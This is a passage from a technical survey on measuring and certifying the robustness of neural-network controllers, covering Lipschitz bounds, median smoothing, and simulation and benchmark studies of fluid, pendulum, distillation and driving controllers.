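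An estimate must be both correct and stable, and these are separate requirements. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robustness certificate for a confidently wrong output guarantees only that the output stays wrong for nearby inputs.

The final distance of the one-variable machine described earlier from its target is at most twice the largest command error, so a position tolerance of 0.02 gives a command tolerance of 0.01. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a similar approach for more complicated machines. It combines the network's error and the disturbance of the state into one added disturbance, and starts from a predictive controller designed to tolerate it.

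A tolerance may also need to be one-sided. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a camera to estimate how well a car's tyres grip the road. The car drives more slowly than necessary if the estimate is too low, but it may go too fast and lose stability if the estimate is too high.

### One small network, measured six ways

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how the measures differ:

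$$u=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2),$$

where relu replaces a negative number with zero. At the input $(1,0)$ the command is 0. Let each input move by up to 0.1. Both sums then stay between 0.8 and 1.2, so relu changes nothing and the formula reduces to $u=2x_2$. The largest possible change of command is exactly 0.2.

At the input $(-0.05,\,0)$ both sums are negative, so both hidden units are off and the command is again 0. But if $x_1$ rises to 0.05 and $x_2$ to 0.1, the first unit switches on and the command becomes 0.15, which is the largest change possible at this input.

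| Measure | Compared with the true largest change | Cost | At (1, 0): true value 0.2 | At (−0.05, 0): true value 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change among random samples | Never above it | One evaluation per sample | Below 0.2 | Below 0.15 |
| Gradient search from the centre | Never above it | Tens of evaluations with gradients | 0.2 | 0 |
| Jacobian norm × 0.1 | Above or below | One gradient per command | 0.2 | 0 |
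| Interval arithmetic | Never below it | About two evaluations | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Exact local Lipschitz constant × 0.1 | Never below it | Impractical for large networks | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product of layer norms × 0.1 | Never below it | One norm per layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

### Random noise

The simplest measure is the spread of the commands when random noise is added to the input. At $(1,0)$, noise drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 gives the command a standard deviation of about 0.115. The largest change in the command among 100 samples is about 0.198 on average, very close to the true maximum.

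Sampling works much less well when there are many inputs. If a controller adds up 100 inputs and each can change by up to 0.1, its command can change by as much as 10 when all the errors have the same sign. Random errors mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the change is only 0.58, and the largest change among 10,000 samples is typically about 2.3. The standard deviation is a good guide to how much a command will jitter under ordinary noise, but it can greatly understate the worst case.

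The same weakness affects Lipschitz constants estimated from data. *Beyond Wave Variables* (Mitiche, Ferguene and Oussalah, 2025) reports a Lipschitz constant of 0.4467 for a model trained to clean up the signals between a human operator and a remote robot, and concludes that the model cannot amplify disturbances. The procedure takes the largest ratio of output change to input change over random pairs of test points, which gives only a lower bound on the constant. The reported figure is also an average over two outputs, whose separate values are 0.860 and 0.033. The test points are predictions from three other learned models that process the signals first, so the ratio leaves out those models' effect on sensor noise. The final stage is a sum of decision trees, which jumps where an input crosses a threshold, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its output never changes.

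### Gradient search

A gradient search looks for the worst case by computing the direction in which the command changes fastest, moving the input a little that way, bringing it back inside the perturbation set if necessary, and repeating. At $(1,0)$, this leads straight to $x_2=0.1$, which gives the exact worst case.

At $(-0.05,0)$ the slope is zero in every direction, so a search that starts there never moves and finds no change. Half of the starting points inside the box would lead it to the true value of 0.15. Real networks have many more flat regions and local peaks, so a search that finds nothing may just be a poor search. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands known attacks but fails once someone runs a stronger or better-tuned one.

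A successful search is solid evidence, though, because it produces a specific input for which the command changes that much, and an engineer can replay that input in a simulator.

### The Jacobian

The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of each command with respect to each input. Its norm at a point is the steepest slope there. When inputs and commands are both measured in the maximum norm, the Jacobian's norm is its largest row sum of absolute values. At $(1,0)$ the Jacobian is $(0,\,2)$, so its norm is 2, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the correct 0.2.

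The Jacobian norm at a point is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant of any region around it, because the region contains that slope and perhaps steeper ones. Multiplying the norm by the size of the perturbation can underestimate or overestimate the change in the command over a perturbation set. At $(-0.05,0)$ the estimate is 0, while the actual change is 0.15. The estimate is too high if the command flattens out as it approaches the actuator's limit.

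Computing the slope at many points reduces the risk of missing a steep spot. The CLEVER method uses extreme value statistics to extrapolate from the sampled slopes to the steepest one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this gives a tighter estimate but no formal guarantee.

### Proved upper limits

Interval arithmetic tracks the range of possible values through the network. At $(1,0)$ each hidden unit's output lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4 for their difference. The true range is half as wide because the two units share their inputs. For one to reach 1.2 while the other is at 0.8, $x_2$ would have to be 0.2, twice what the box allows. Interval arithmetic does not account for this dependence, and in deep networks the overestimate can grow from layer to layer. At $(-0.05,0)$ the computed range is exact because the extreme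 values can occur together.

An even simpler method is to multiply the layer norms. Each layer can stretch a change by at most its own norm, so the whole network can stretch it by at most the product. In the maximum norm, both layers of the small network have norm 2, which gives a limit of $2\times2\times0.1=0.4$. In the Euclidean norm, both layers have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. The corner of the box is 0.141 from its centre in that norm, which gives a limit of 0.283. Both limits are valid for the same box and differ only because of the choice of norm.

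This product is a limit that holds for every possible input, so it can be loose at a particular one. At $(-1,0)$, both hidden units stay off over the whole box and the command cannot change, but the limit is still 0.4. The looseness multiplies with every layer, as in the 30-layer network.

Xu and Sivaranjani get a much lower limit by restricting the inputs to a small ball. Working through the network layer by layer, they compute the range of values that can reach each unit, and from it the smallest and largest slope the unit can have. If every unit in a layer has a fixed slope, that layer is linear and merges with the next. On the small network at $(1,0)$, the merged layer is

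$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which recovers the exact slope. Where slopes can vary, their method solves a small optimisation problem for each layer, so its computing time grows only in proportion to the depth. In the 30-layer network, the tightest version of the limit dropped sharply once the ball's radius was down to 1/25, and for the smallest balls it came close to the slope at the centre. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which in practice confines exact methods to small networks.

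They also compared two digit-reading networks with the same layout, both at least 98% accurate on test images. One was trained normally, and the other was trained with a penalty on steep slopes. The second network had lower certified local constants and failed less often under attack at every radius they tried. Clean accuracy would not have revealed this difference. These networks are classifiers, but the constants describe their numerical scores.

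A proved limit on sensitivity can mislead too, because it may be high only because the proof is loose. It also applies only to inputs within the region the proof covers. Another option is to keep the norm of every layer at or below 1 during training. Brau and colleagues explain how to build such networks, and an engineer knows their Lipschitz constant in advance without any analysis.

A small global Lipschitz constant does not guarantee good control, however. Wang and colleagues compared two controllers for a three-variable system, one with a constant of 251 and the other with 0.72. Without sensor errors, the first kept the system within its limits from 91% of 500 random starting states and the second from 88.6%. The gap is too small to rank them, but the controller with the smaller constant showed no advantage.

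### Median smoothing

Smoothing replaces the network $f$ with a new function that is easier to bound, whereas the methods so far analyse $f$ itself. The engineer adds Gaussian noise $G$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every input, evaluates $f$ on many noisy copies and combines the results. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight robustness guarantee for smoothed classifiers, which combine the results by vote.

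When the output is a number, the mean can replace the vote, but *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that the basic guarantee for the mean is weak. The guarantee uses only the mean and the lowest and highest values the output can take, so it has to allow for a few extreme values that could move the mean a long way. Suppose a steering command can range from −30 to 30 degrees, its mean is 0 and an attacker can move the input by $1.44\sigma$. The guarantee then allows the mean to reach 25.5 degrees, even if almost all the noisy commands are within a degree or two of zero.

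The median avoids this. Let $m(x)$ be the median of $f(x+G)$, and suppose that the input may change by any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now stands for the size of the input change. For a threshold $t$, let $P_t(x)$ be the probability that $f(x+G)\le t$. A shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. This lowers $P_t$ most when the inputs with $f\le t$ fill exactly one side of a plane at right angles to the shift. For a Gaussian cloud, that worst case gives

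$$\Phi^{-1}\big(P_t(x+\delta)\big)\ge\Phi^{-1}\big(P_t(x)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Now choose $t$ so that a share $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the noisy outputs at $x$ lie at or below it. The right side is then $\epsilon/\sigma-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, which is not negative. So $P_t(x+\delta)$ is at least one half, and the median at the shifted input cannot exceed $t$. The same argument from below completes the range:

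$$q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;m(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}(x),$$

where $q_p(x)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the noisy outputs do not exceed. If $\epsilon=\sigma$, the range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile. It needs no limits on the output and no knowledge of the network's weights.

On the small network at $(1,0)$, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ gives commands with a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The 84th percentile is 0.2, so the guarantee for Euclidean changes of up to 0.1 is exact. The guarantee is looser for functions that bend.

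Zhang and Frank rescue the mean by measuring more about the function. If $C$ is the variance of the noisy outputs and $\|\mathbf G\|$ the slope of their mean, an input change of size $R$ moves the mean by at most

$$R\,\|\mathbf G\|+\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\|\mathbf G\|^2}\;\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}\,.$$

The first term is the change along the slope. The second accounts for variation the slope does not explain, and is zero for a straight line. With a command tolerance of 0.2 and $\sigma=0.1$, this formula certifies the small network for the full radius of 0.1, while the simpler formula, which uses only the variance, certifies it for 0.083. On the rotated digits, using the slope raised the average certified radius from 0.09 to 0.21, with output limits included in both cases.

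At a noise level of 0.5, they also tested the certificates with a gradient search. The smallest change it found that broke the tolerance averaged 3.4 times the certified radius, and the true limit lies between the two. This average excludes 18 of the 100 images, for which the search found no failure up to its own limit. For two images, it found a failure inside the certified radius. The formula is exact, but its inputs are estimated from samples, so the certificates hold only with a stated confidence.

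Many controllers have several outputs. Chiang and colleagues bound each output separately. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds the change in all of them together, measured by a distance function that the engineer chooses.

Adding Gaussian noise of equal size to every input certifies only a spherical region, which is a poor match for sensors with different units. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that use unequal noise to certify regions that are wider along some inputs than others. Dividing each input by its tolerance before adding equal noise has much the same effect.

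### A car that estimates road grip

Yang and colleagues applied median smoothing to a network that estimates cornering stiffness from a car's camera image, rather than to the steering command. Cornering stiffness is the sideways force that a tyre produces for a given angle of slip. A robust controller takes the guaranteed range of the median, widened to allow for the estimator's own error $\beta$, as the range of possible stiffness values. It then chooses a safe speed and steering settings to suit the whole range. A larger attack widens the range, and the car slows down or even stops.

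The theorem computes this range from the clean image, which a car under attack does not have. The car can instead compute the range from the attacked image, and that range must contain the clean median. But it then has to extend the range by $\beta$ at both ends, because the theorem's formula, which takes the wider of the percentile range and the median plus or minus $\beta$, could leave out the true value.

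The test images came from a driving simulator and two sets of real road recordings. Without an attack, the plain estimator had a mean squared error between 0.008 and 0.017, and the car was stable. A gradient-based attack raised the error to between 0.43 and 0.45 and the instability score from 0 to 200 on all three sets. With median smoothing, the score stayed at 0 at every noise level tested.

Yang and colleagues report how much safe speed is lost to smoothing on clean images, but not the smoothed estimator's error. On clean images, the smoothed system's safe speed was about 0.2% lower than the plain system's with the least noise and about 1% lower with the most. The loss may be small partly because grip varies slowly and a rough estimate is enough for the task.

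Smoothing can reduce accuracy far more elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues smoothed a network that draws boxes around objects in images, and its average precision fell from 48.66% to 31.93%. In one of Schumann and colleagues' experiments on roundabout data, averaging over noisy positions raised the error on undisturbed paths from 0.116 to 0.341 metres but lowered the error under the weakest attack from 4.989 to 1.405 metres. For the other prediction network tested on this data, adding noise to the control inputs slightly improved accuracy even without an attack. But the highest level of this noise, applied to the first network without retraining, doubled its error under attack to 10.6 metres.

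Smoothing also adds computing time. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies of every image, and Schumann and colleagues used 20. The guarantee applies to the smoothed function, so a controller needs these extra evaluations at every time step, not only during certification. The added time weakens the main reason for fitting a fast network.

### Measuring the machine

Even an exact value of $D$ describes only the command. To see what the machine does, an engineer can run the closed loop twice from the same starting state, with and without the perturbation, and compare the final states. The engineer can also measure the tracking error, which is the average distance from the intended path over the whole run, or search for the smallest disturbance that makes the machine fail, for example by leaving its lane.

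How long a command error lasts can matter more than its size. Take a slow machine whose distance from the target shrinks by 5% per step:

$$x_{t+1}=0.95\,x_t+e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the command error. A constant error of 0.01 adds up until the machine rests $0.01/(1-0.95)=0.2$ from its target. An error of 0.3 that changes sign at every step moves the machine by only $0.3/(1+0.95)\approx0.15$. A test that looked only at commands would rate the second error thirty times worse, although it does less harm. If failure means a distance of more than 1, a constant error just above 0.05 is enough to cause it, whereas an alternating error would have to exceed 1.95. The smallest failing disturbance therefore has no definite value until the engineer specifies how the disturbance may vary over time.

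Wang and colleagues tested a copied controller on an oscillator and found that its commands changed far more than the outcomes did. They added up the absolute size of the commands over 100 steps. Under random measurement noise, this total rose from 94.6 to 384, yet the share of starting states from which the system stayed within its limits remained at 98.4%. Under an optimised attack, the total rose to 837 and the share fell to 95.2%. Even when the system stays safe, the extra effort would use energy and wear out an actuator.

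Tracking error can also show that too little sensitivity is harmful. *Neural-ESO* (2026) tests a controller that combines a network with an observer, an algorithm that estimates disturbances, under four limits on the network's Lipschitz constant. With a limit of 0.2, the average tracking error was 2.73 centimetres in normal conditions and 1.69 in conditions unlike the training data. The corresponding errors were 0.71 and 0.63 centimetres with a limit of 0.5, 0.37 and 1.53 with a limit of 1, and 1.43 and 2.59 with a limit of 2. An engineer who chose by accuracy in normal conditions would pick a limit of 1, but the error would then roughly quadruple when conditions changed, whereas it would change little with a limit of 0.5.

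None of these averages measures how close a machine is to failure. Suppose that the one-variable machine $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ has an actuator that cannot deliver a command larger than 1. If an outside push moves the machine 4.9 away from its target, it returns close to the target after about 30 steps. If the push moves it 5.1 away, no controller can bring it back. A series of tests with pushes of up to 4.9 would find almost no change in the final state every time.

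## Simulation experiments with controllers trained to copy an expert

In a simulation, an engineer can start a learned controller and its expert from the same state and compare the results. In 2021 Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues did this with the simulated fluid mentioned earlier, whose motion follows an unstable version of Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. The simulation tracks the fluid's state at 64 points, and the controller has to bring all 64 values to zero using two commands.

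### Accurate networks that fail to stabilise a fluid

The expert is an algorithm that computes the sequence of commands that minimizes the combined disturbance in the fluid and control effort from a given starting state. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues ran it from random starting states and trained networks on 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the resulting trajectories. Each network had five hidden layers of 32 units. They trained each design ten times on each amount of data, with new trajectories and new initial weights each time. They measured the test error on the 66,060 separate test points mentioned earlier.

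They then ran each network in the closed loop. In a local test, they found the state near the target where the fluid would rest under the network's commands and checked whether small deviations from it die out. In a harder test, they ran every controller from the same 100 states at the edge of the training region. They considered a controller unreliable if the fluid failed to settle in even one run.

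Standard networks needed high accuracy to pass even the local test. In the 100 runs, more accurate networks were more stable on average, but some very accurate ones still failed. In one example, the fluid followed the expert's path closely until about time 15 and then became unstable. Among the networks that stabilised the fluid, those with lower test error tended to have lower control cost. Test error therefore predicted the efficiency of stable networks fairly well, but it predicted stability poorly.

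These runs had no sensor errors. The only disturbance was the error in the network's commands, which counts as a push on the machine in the boundedness lemma described earlier.

### A linear controller inside the network

The repair uses a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It replaces the machine's equations with a linear approximation at the target and computes the best linear response, $-Kx$, where $K$ is a matrix of gains. If the target is $x=0$ and holding the machine there takes no command, the repaired controller is

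$$\hat u(x)=\sigma\big(-Kx+\mathcal N(x)-\mathcal N(0)\big),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the network and $\sigma$ smoothly limits the command to the actuator's range. Subtracting $\mathcal N(0)$ makes the command at the target exactly zero, so the machine can rest there. An ordinary network does not guarantee this. Near the target, $-Kx$ supplies roughly the right response, and the network mainly has to learn the corrections needed further away.

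Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues call this design u-QRnet. A related design, λ-QRnet, applies the same idea to the gradient of the optimal cost, then uses a formula to compute the command from that gradient. Every network of both designs, even those with very low test accuracy, stabilised the fluid in all 100 runs. Standard networks that learned the command failed as readily as those that learned the optimal cost, so the improvement probably comes from the linear term rather than the choice of what to learn.

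The formula alone does not guarantee stability, because the network's slope at the target adds to that of the linear term. The one-variable controller with the ripple, $-0.7x+0.01\sin(200x)$, has this form, with $-0.7x$ as the linear term and the ripple as $\mathcal N$, but its target is unstable. In the fluid experiment, the networks' slopes were small enough for LQR to tolerate, because it can handle fairly large errors in its gains.

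Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, closed this gap by subtracting the slope as well. One of their designs replaces the network's contribution with

$$\mathcal N(x)-\mathcal N(0)-\mathcal N'(0)\,x .$$

The controller's slope at the target is then exactly $-K$ whatever the weights are, so even a badly trained network is stable there. Stability is guaranteed only in some region around the target, which may be small. For the ripple, $\mathcal N'(0)=2$ and the corrected command is $-2.7x+0.01\sin(200x)$. The machine now converges if it starts within about 0.012 of the target, but from further away it overshoots by more at every step and diverges. The correction must therefore be in place during training, as it is in the 2022 designs, so that the fitted weights can compensate for it away from the target.

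The same paper repeats the fluid experiment with similar results and adds a harder one on a simulated fixed-wing drone with 13 state variables and four commands (throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder). The starting states include any roll angle and altitudes up to 150 metres from the target. Most standard networks failed to stabilise the drone, even when well trained. Some brought it to steady flight at the wrong altitude or on the wrong course. The repaired networks also failed from some starting states, but they clearly did better than the standard ones and recovered from some states where LQR alone failed. In one run that both could handle, the quantity being minimised was 36% above its optimum with LQR and about 1% above with a repaired network. The simulation leaves out wind, and Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues list sensor noise and changes in the machine's parameters among the things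 that still need testing.

### Training data from the copy's own runs

*Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (2022) attributes much of the failure of standard training to the network drifting to states missing from the expert's data. It proposes collecting new data in stages. An engineer trains a first network on the expert's paths, runs it to a preset time, asks the expert for new optimal paths from the states it reached, and trains again with these paths included. The engineer then runs the retrained network to the next preset time and repeats the process.

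A stable loop reduces this shift in states but does not remove it. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) considers a network that takes over from the controller that collected its training data. If $\tilde\theta$ is the error in the network's parameters, the states eventually move by about

$$\Delta x\approx(I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\,\tilde\theta .$$

At each step, the parameter error gives the machine a push $\Lambda\tilde\theta$, and the loop multiplies any existing deviation by $\Phi$. For the slow one-variable machine described earlier, $\Phi=0.95$ and the shift is twenty times the push, so a stable loop like this can still carry the machine well outside its training data.

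*Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (Fabiani, 2026) analyses a related question: how far the final state can move if one training sample changes. The bound separates the sample's effect on the learned function from the loop's tendency to amplify or damp the resulting difference. In several common cases the sample's effect shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, but the amplification depends on the dynamics. This may help explain why, in the fluid experiment, repeated training with the same amount of data produced both stable and unstable controllers.

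### High average scores and trajectories that never settle

The 100 runs in the fluid experiment began at random states, so they could miss a rare state from which the controller performs badly. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) describes a deliberate search for such states in two standard test problems: swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright, and doing the same with a pole on a moving cart.

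Their original controller is a large network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a computer adjusts the weights to raise a score. For the pendulum, the score subtracts a penalty at every step for the angle from upright, the speed and the effort, so the best possible value is zero. Cyranka and colleagues then used the original network as an expert. They fitted a network with ten hidden units to its commands, and also short formulas built from additions, multiplications and divisions. Engineers often prefer such formulas for critical machines because a person can read them. Copying alone worked badly (one formula scored −1,061 on average), so they tuned the copies further to raise their scores. They also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published earlier:

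$$a=-7.08\sin\theta-\frac{13.39\sin\theta+3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta}+0.27,$$

where $a$ is the torque, $\theta$ the angle from upright and $\omega$ the angular speed.

The perturbation in these tests is a change in the simulator. A simulator approximates continuous motion in small time steps, here 0.05 seconds long. The training simulator updates the pendulum's speed first and uses the new speed to update the angle, whereas the simpler explicit scheme, which approximates the same pendulum, uses the old speed.

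| Pendulum controller | Average score, training simulator | Average score, explicit scheme | Worst run found, training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| Two newly fitted formulas | −165 and −207 | −659 and −604 | −9,870 (one formula) |

The averages come from 100 runs of 200 steps, and the worst runs last 1,000 steps. In the training simulator, the published formula and the original network score about the same on average. Under the explicit scheme, the formula's average score is about five times worse, while the network's hardly changes. The score of −9,870 is almost exactly what a pendulum would get by hanging straight down, motionless, for all 1,000 steps.

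Cyranka and colleagues looked for the worst runs with an evolutionary search, which tries a set of starting states, keeps those with the largest total penalty, and samples new ones around them. If a bad run seemed to repeat itself, they tried to prove that the simulated system has a repeating orbit and that rounding errors had not created it.

The proof treats the $m$ states of the suspected orbit as one long vector $X$ and defines a function $G(X)$ that is zero exactly when every state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first, up to a whole number of turns. The computer has only an approximate solution $\bar X$. It calculates a matrix $A$ that roughly inverts the derivative of $G$ and considers the correction step

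$$T(X)=X-A\,G(X).$$

Suppose that the correction step $T$ moves $\bar X$ by at most $Y$, and that within a distance $r$ of $\bar X$ it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most $Z<1$. If $Y/(1-Z)\le r$, repeated corrections converge to an exact orbit within a distance $r$ of $\bar X$. The program computes $Y$ and $Z$ with interval arithmetic, so the result allows for all rounding errors.

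They proved that, under the explicit scheme, the published formula has an orbit in which the pendulum swings through a full circle every 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds, and never settles. The orbit attracts nearby states, and some ordinary simulated runs ended in it. They also proved that similar orbits exist under both schemes with steps as short as 0.001 seconds, where the two schemes nearly agree, so the fault is not just a result of the explicit scheme being a crude approximation at the original step size. The training simulator's coarse steps seem to have hidden the fault.

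Cyranka and colleagues proved that the newly fitted formulas also have persistent orbits, and one has an orbit even in the training simulator. The published formula's orbits could have come from dividing by $\cos\theta$, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, but the new formulas contain no such division. The search found no stable orbit for the original pendulum network, but did find runs with scores far below average.

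On the cart, the original network's average score was about 383 in its training simulator and 381 under the other scheme. The small network fell from 333 to 273 and the formula from 334 to 220. Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but the worst runs do not follow this order. Under the other scheme, the worst run found for the small network scored about −2.7 million and the formula's about −41,000. The original network had a run of −396,000 when the time step was also halved. These runs use a modified score that penalises speed and does not end the run when the cart leaves its track, so a real cart would have hit the end stop long before its score fell that low. The experiments cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between networks and formulas, because they test only a few controllers of each kind on two small problems,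 but they do show that a short, readable formula may be less robust than the network it came from.

### Wrong sensors and wrong outputs in a distillation column

Turan and Jäschke tested larger errors on a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates two liquids by repeated boiling and condensing. The model has 25 stages and 50 state variables. The controller sets the flow of liquid returned at the top and the flow of vapour from the bottom, and it must keep both products 99% pure while the feed varies.

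Turan and Jäschke trained their controllers by simulating the whole closed loop and adjusting the weights to reduce the control cost directly. They used a predictive controller with perfect knowledge of the column as a benchmark, and used its simulated runs to choose the starting states for training. The networks did not learn to reproduce its commands, so imitation error can't explain the differences between these controllers, which come largely from the measurements each one uses.

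One controller reads all 30 available measurements, including the feed's flow rate, temperature and liquid fraction. Another reads only four temperatures, which an engineer chose from the middle sections of the column. A third reads nine measurements that a penalty selected automatically during training, seven of them temperatures from the lower part of the column and two describing the feed. With perfect sensors, the cumulative cost on a test sequence was 0.0092 with 30 measurements, 0.0087 with four and 0.0142 with nine, compared with 0.0076 for the benchmark. These costs alone give little reason to choose between 30 measurements and four.

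Turan and Jäschke had trained all three controllers with sensor errors drawn from a bell curve and cut off at a maximum size. They then set every sensor error to one of its two extreme values, more than three times the typical error. The controller with 30 measurements now gave the most erratic commands and controlled the column's temperatures worst, while the one with four controlled them best. According to Turan and Jäschke, the 30-measurement controller had probably learned to cancel sensor errors by combining many readings, which works only while the errors behave as they did in training.

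In another test, the sensors were perfect but the column received 10% more liquid and 10% less vapour than the controller had specified. The benchmark performed best, followed by the controller with four temperatures. The other two learned controllers rely partly on feedforward, which means they measure a change in the feed and correct for it before it affects the column. This is fast and accurate if the column responds as expected, but a feed measurement contains no information about a faulty valve. The four-input controller had only the column's temperatures, which do reflect such a fault, so it had to learn to respond to what was actually happening. The 10% error in the liquid flow is also large, at about 0.26 kilomoles per minute, when the feed varies by only 0.2 in either direction.

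None of the learned controllers removed the error completely, because none has a memory that could accumulate a lasting deviation and increase the correction in response. The comparison relies mainly on plots of one controller of each kind, so it is better evidence for the explanation than for any estimate of how much more robust a controller is with four measurements.

A fourth controller, trained on 30 measurements without sensor errors, shows again that commands and outcomes can differ. Noise changed its commands much more than those of the counterpart trained with noise, but the column's temperatures were very similar under both controllers.

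### Compressed driving networks

Engineers also change a controller after training, often to fit it onto a small computer. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) studied this process in one driving network in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*. The network has 73,986 parameters and steers a small simulated robot car. Its 29 inputs summarise what separate software infers from a camera, such as the distance to the lane centre or to a stop line. The researchers left that software unchanged.

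Irfan and colleagues tested each version on five tasks: lane following on a small loop, lane following on a large loop, the large loop with crossing pedestrians, the large loop with a stop sign, and the large loop with both. Each version drove every task from the same eight starting conditions. It passed a task only if it met all the limits on collisions, stop violations, lane departures and other failures. They set these limits before seeing any results.

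The first step was pruning, which removed the hidden units with the weakest connections and left 6,210 parameters. The pruned network failed all five tasks. It completed three of eight runs on each of the lane-following tasks and none of the runs with pedestrians, and it drove through the stop line in every run of the stop-sign task.

To restore a pruned driving network's abilities, researchers trained it to copy the original network's commands, a technique called knowledge distillation. They did this twice, with the same method and training budget but different rehearsal states, the states on which the small network practises. The network that practised only on states from the combined task completed every run of both stop-sign tasks and none of the others. It could handle pedestrians and a stop sign together, but it couldn't follow the lane on the same loop when both were absent. The network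 that practised on 62,176 states from all five tasks passed all five. Both networks were the same size, so the first one's failures came from its training data and not from a lack of capacity.

The last step, quantisation, stores numbers less precisely to save time or memory. When Irfan and colleagues converted the fully recovered network to 8-bit integers, it still passed the three tasks without a stop sign but failed the two with one. The car stopped correctly, about 20 centimetres before the line, but stayed there until time ran out. Once the car is at rest, its inputs hardly change, so a command of zero tends to be followed by another. A different 8-bit version, trained with the reduced precision, instead drove through the stop line in four of eight runs on the stop-sign task and seven of eight on the combined task. A 16-bit version of the recovered network passed all five tasks, as did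 an 8-bit version of the original, unpruned network. Pruning followed by distillation had apparently produced a network that drove well but had little tolerance for rounding.

Irfan and colleagues also compared each version's commands with the original's, as an open-loop test would. The version that drove through stop lines scored better on this measure than the one that stopped and stayed put. The comparison would also have rejected the 8-bit version of the unpruned network, even though that version passed every task.

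The differences between zero and eight completed runs out of eight are too large to be chance. Completing all eight is weaker evidence that a controller is safe, because one that fails 30% of the time would still complete eight independent runs about 6% of the time. The experiment covers only one small network in one simulator, and Irfan and colleagues do not claim to know why stopping and restarting is so fragile.

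### Cause and frequency

Simulation helps engineers identify causes because they can change one thing and keep everything else the same. The recovered driving network and its 8-bit version came from the same weights and drove from the same starting conditions, so the conversion caused the new failures. A known expert also helps rule out explanations for failure. In the fluid experiment, the expert could compute a successful path from each of the 100 starting states, so the task was possible from all of them. On a road, an engineer seldom knows the ideal command and can't repeat the same moment with a different controller.

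The failure rates in these experiments are not estimates of how often a real machine would fail, because the experiments tested extreme conditions. The fluid experiment started from states at the edge of the training region, Cyranka and colleagues searched for the worst states they could find, and Turan and Jäschke describe their extreme sensor errors as incredibly unlikely. Suppose a controller fails from 1% of such edge states. It will fail about once in 100 hours if the machine reaches the edge once an hour, but about once in 100,000 hours if the machine reaches it once in 1,000 hours. An engineer can learn which figure applies only from records of the machine's actual use, and if those records come from an earlier controller, the machine may reach different states under the new one.

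## Benchmark studies of driving models and robot arms

The simulation experiments above each covered only a few controllers, so they do not show how common the problem is. Benchmarks help answer this because researchers run many controllers through the same tests. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the first such comparisons for driving.

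### Steering error and driving quality

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, to copy an automated expert's steering from camera images. The expert supplied the throttle and brake commands. The networks differed in their training data, depth, loss function and other settings. At eleven points during training, the researchers measured each network's steering error on recorded driving and then let it steer the simulated car on 25 trips. The correlations below are for a town and weather absent from the training data.

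| Error measure | Recorded data | Correlation with share of trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Forward camera, with deliberate steering disturbances | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Forward and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of commands in the wrong class (left, straight or right) | Forward camera | 0.65 |
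| Share of commands wrong by more than a set fraction of the expert's | Forward camera | 0.64 |

The correlation is 0.39, so a linear fit to the squared error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success. This correlation excludes the half of the networks with the largest errors. Including them would probably raise it, but engineers normally choose among good candidates, so the restricted figure is more useful.

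The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what the forward camera would record if the car had turned off course. The error on these images therefore reflects how well a copy predicts the steering needed to recover. This matters because a copy's mistakes change its later inputs.

Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar prediction errors. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. In the new town, another pair had the same mean squared error, 0.0066, but one network completed 1 of its 25 trips and the other completed 14.

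They also checked whether the network with the lowest error was the best driver, meaning the one that completed the most trips. They did this for six design choices in each of two towns. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of the 12 cases, and choosing at random would have found the best driver in 4 or 5. Choosing by the last measure in the table found it in 10.

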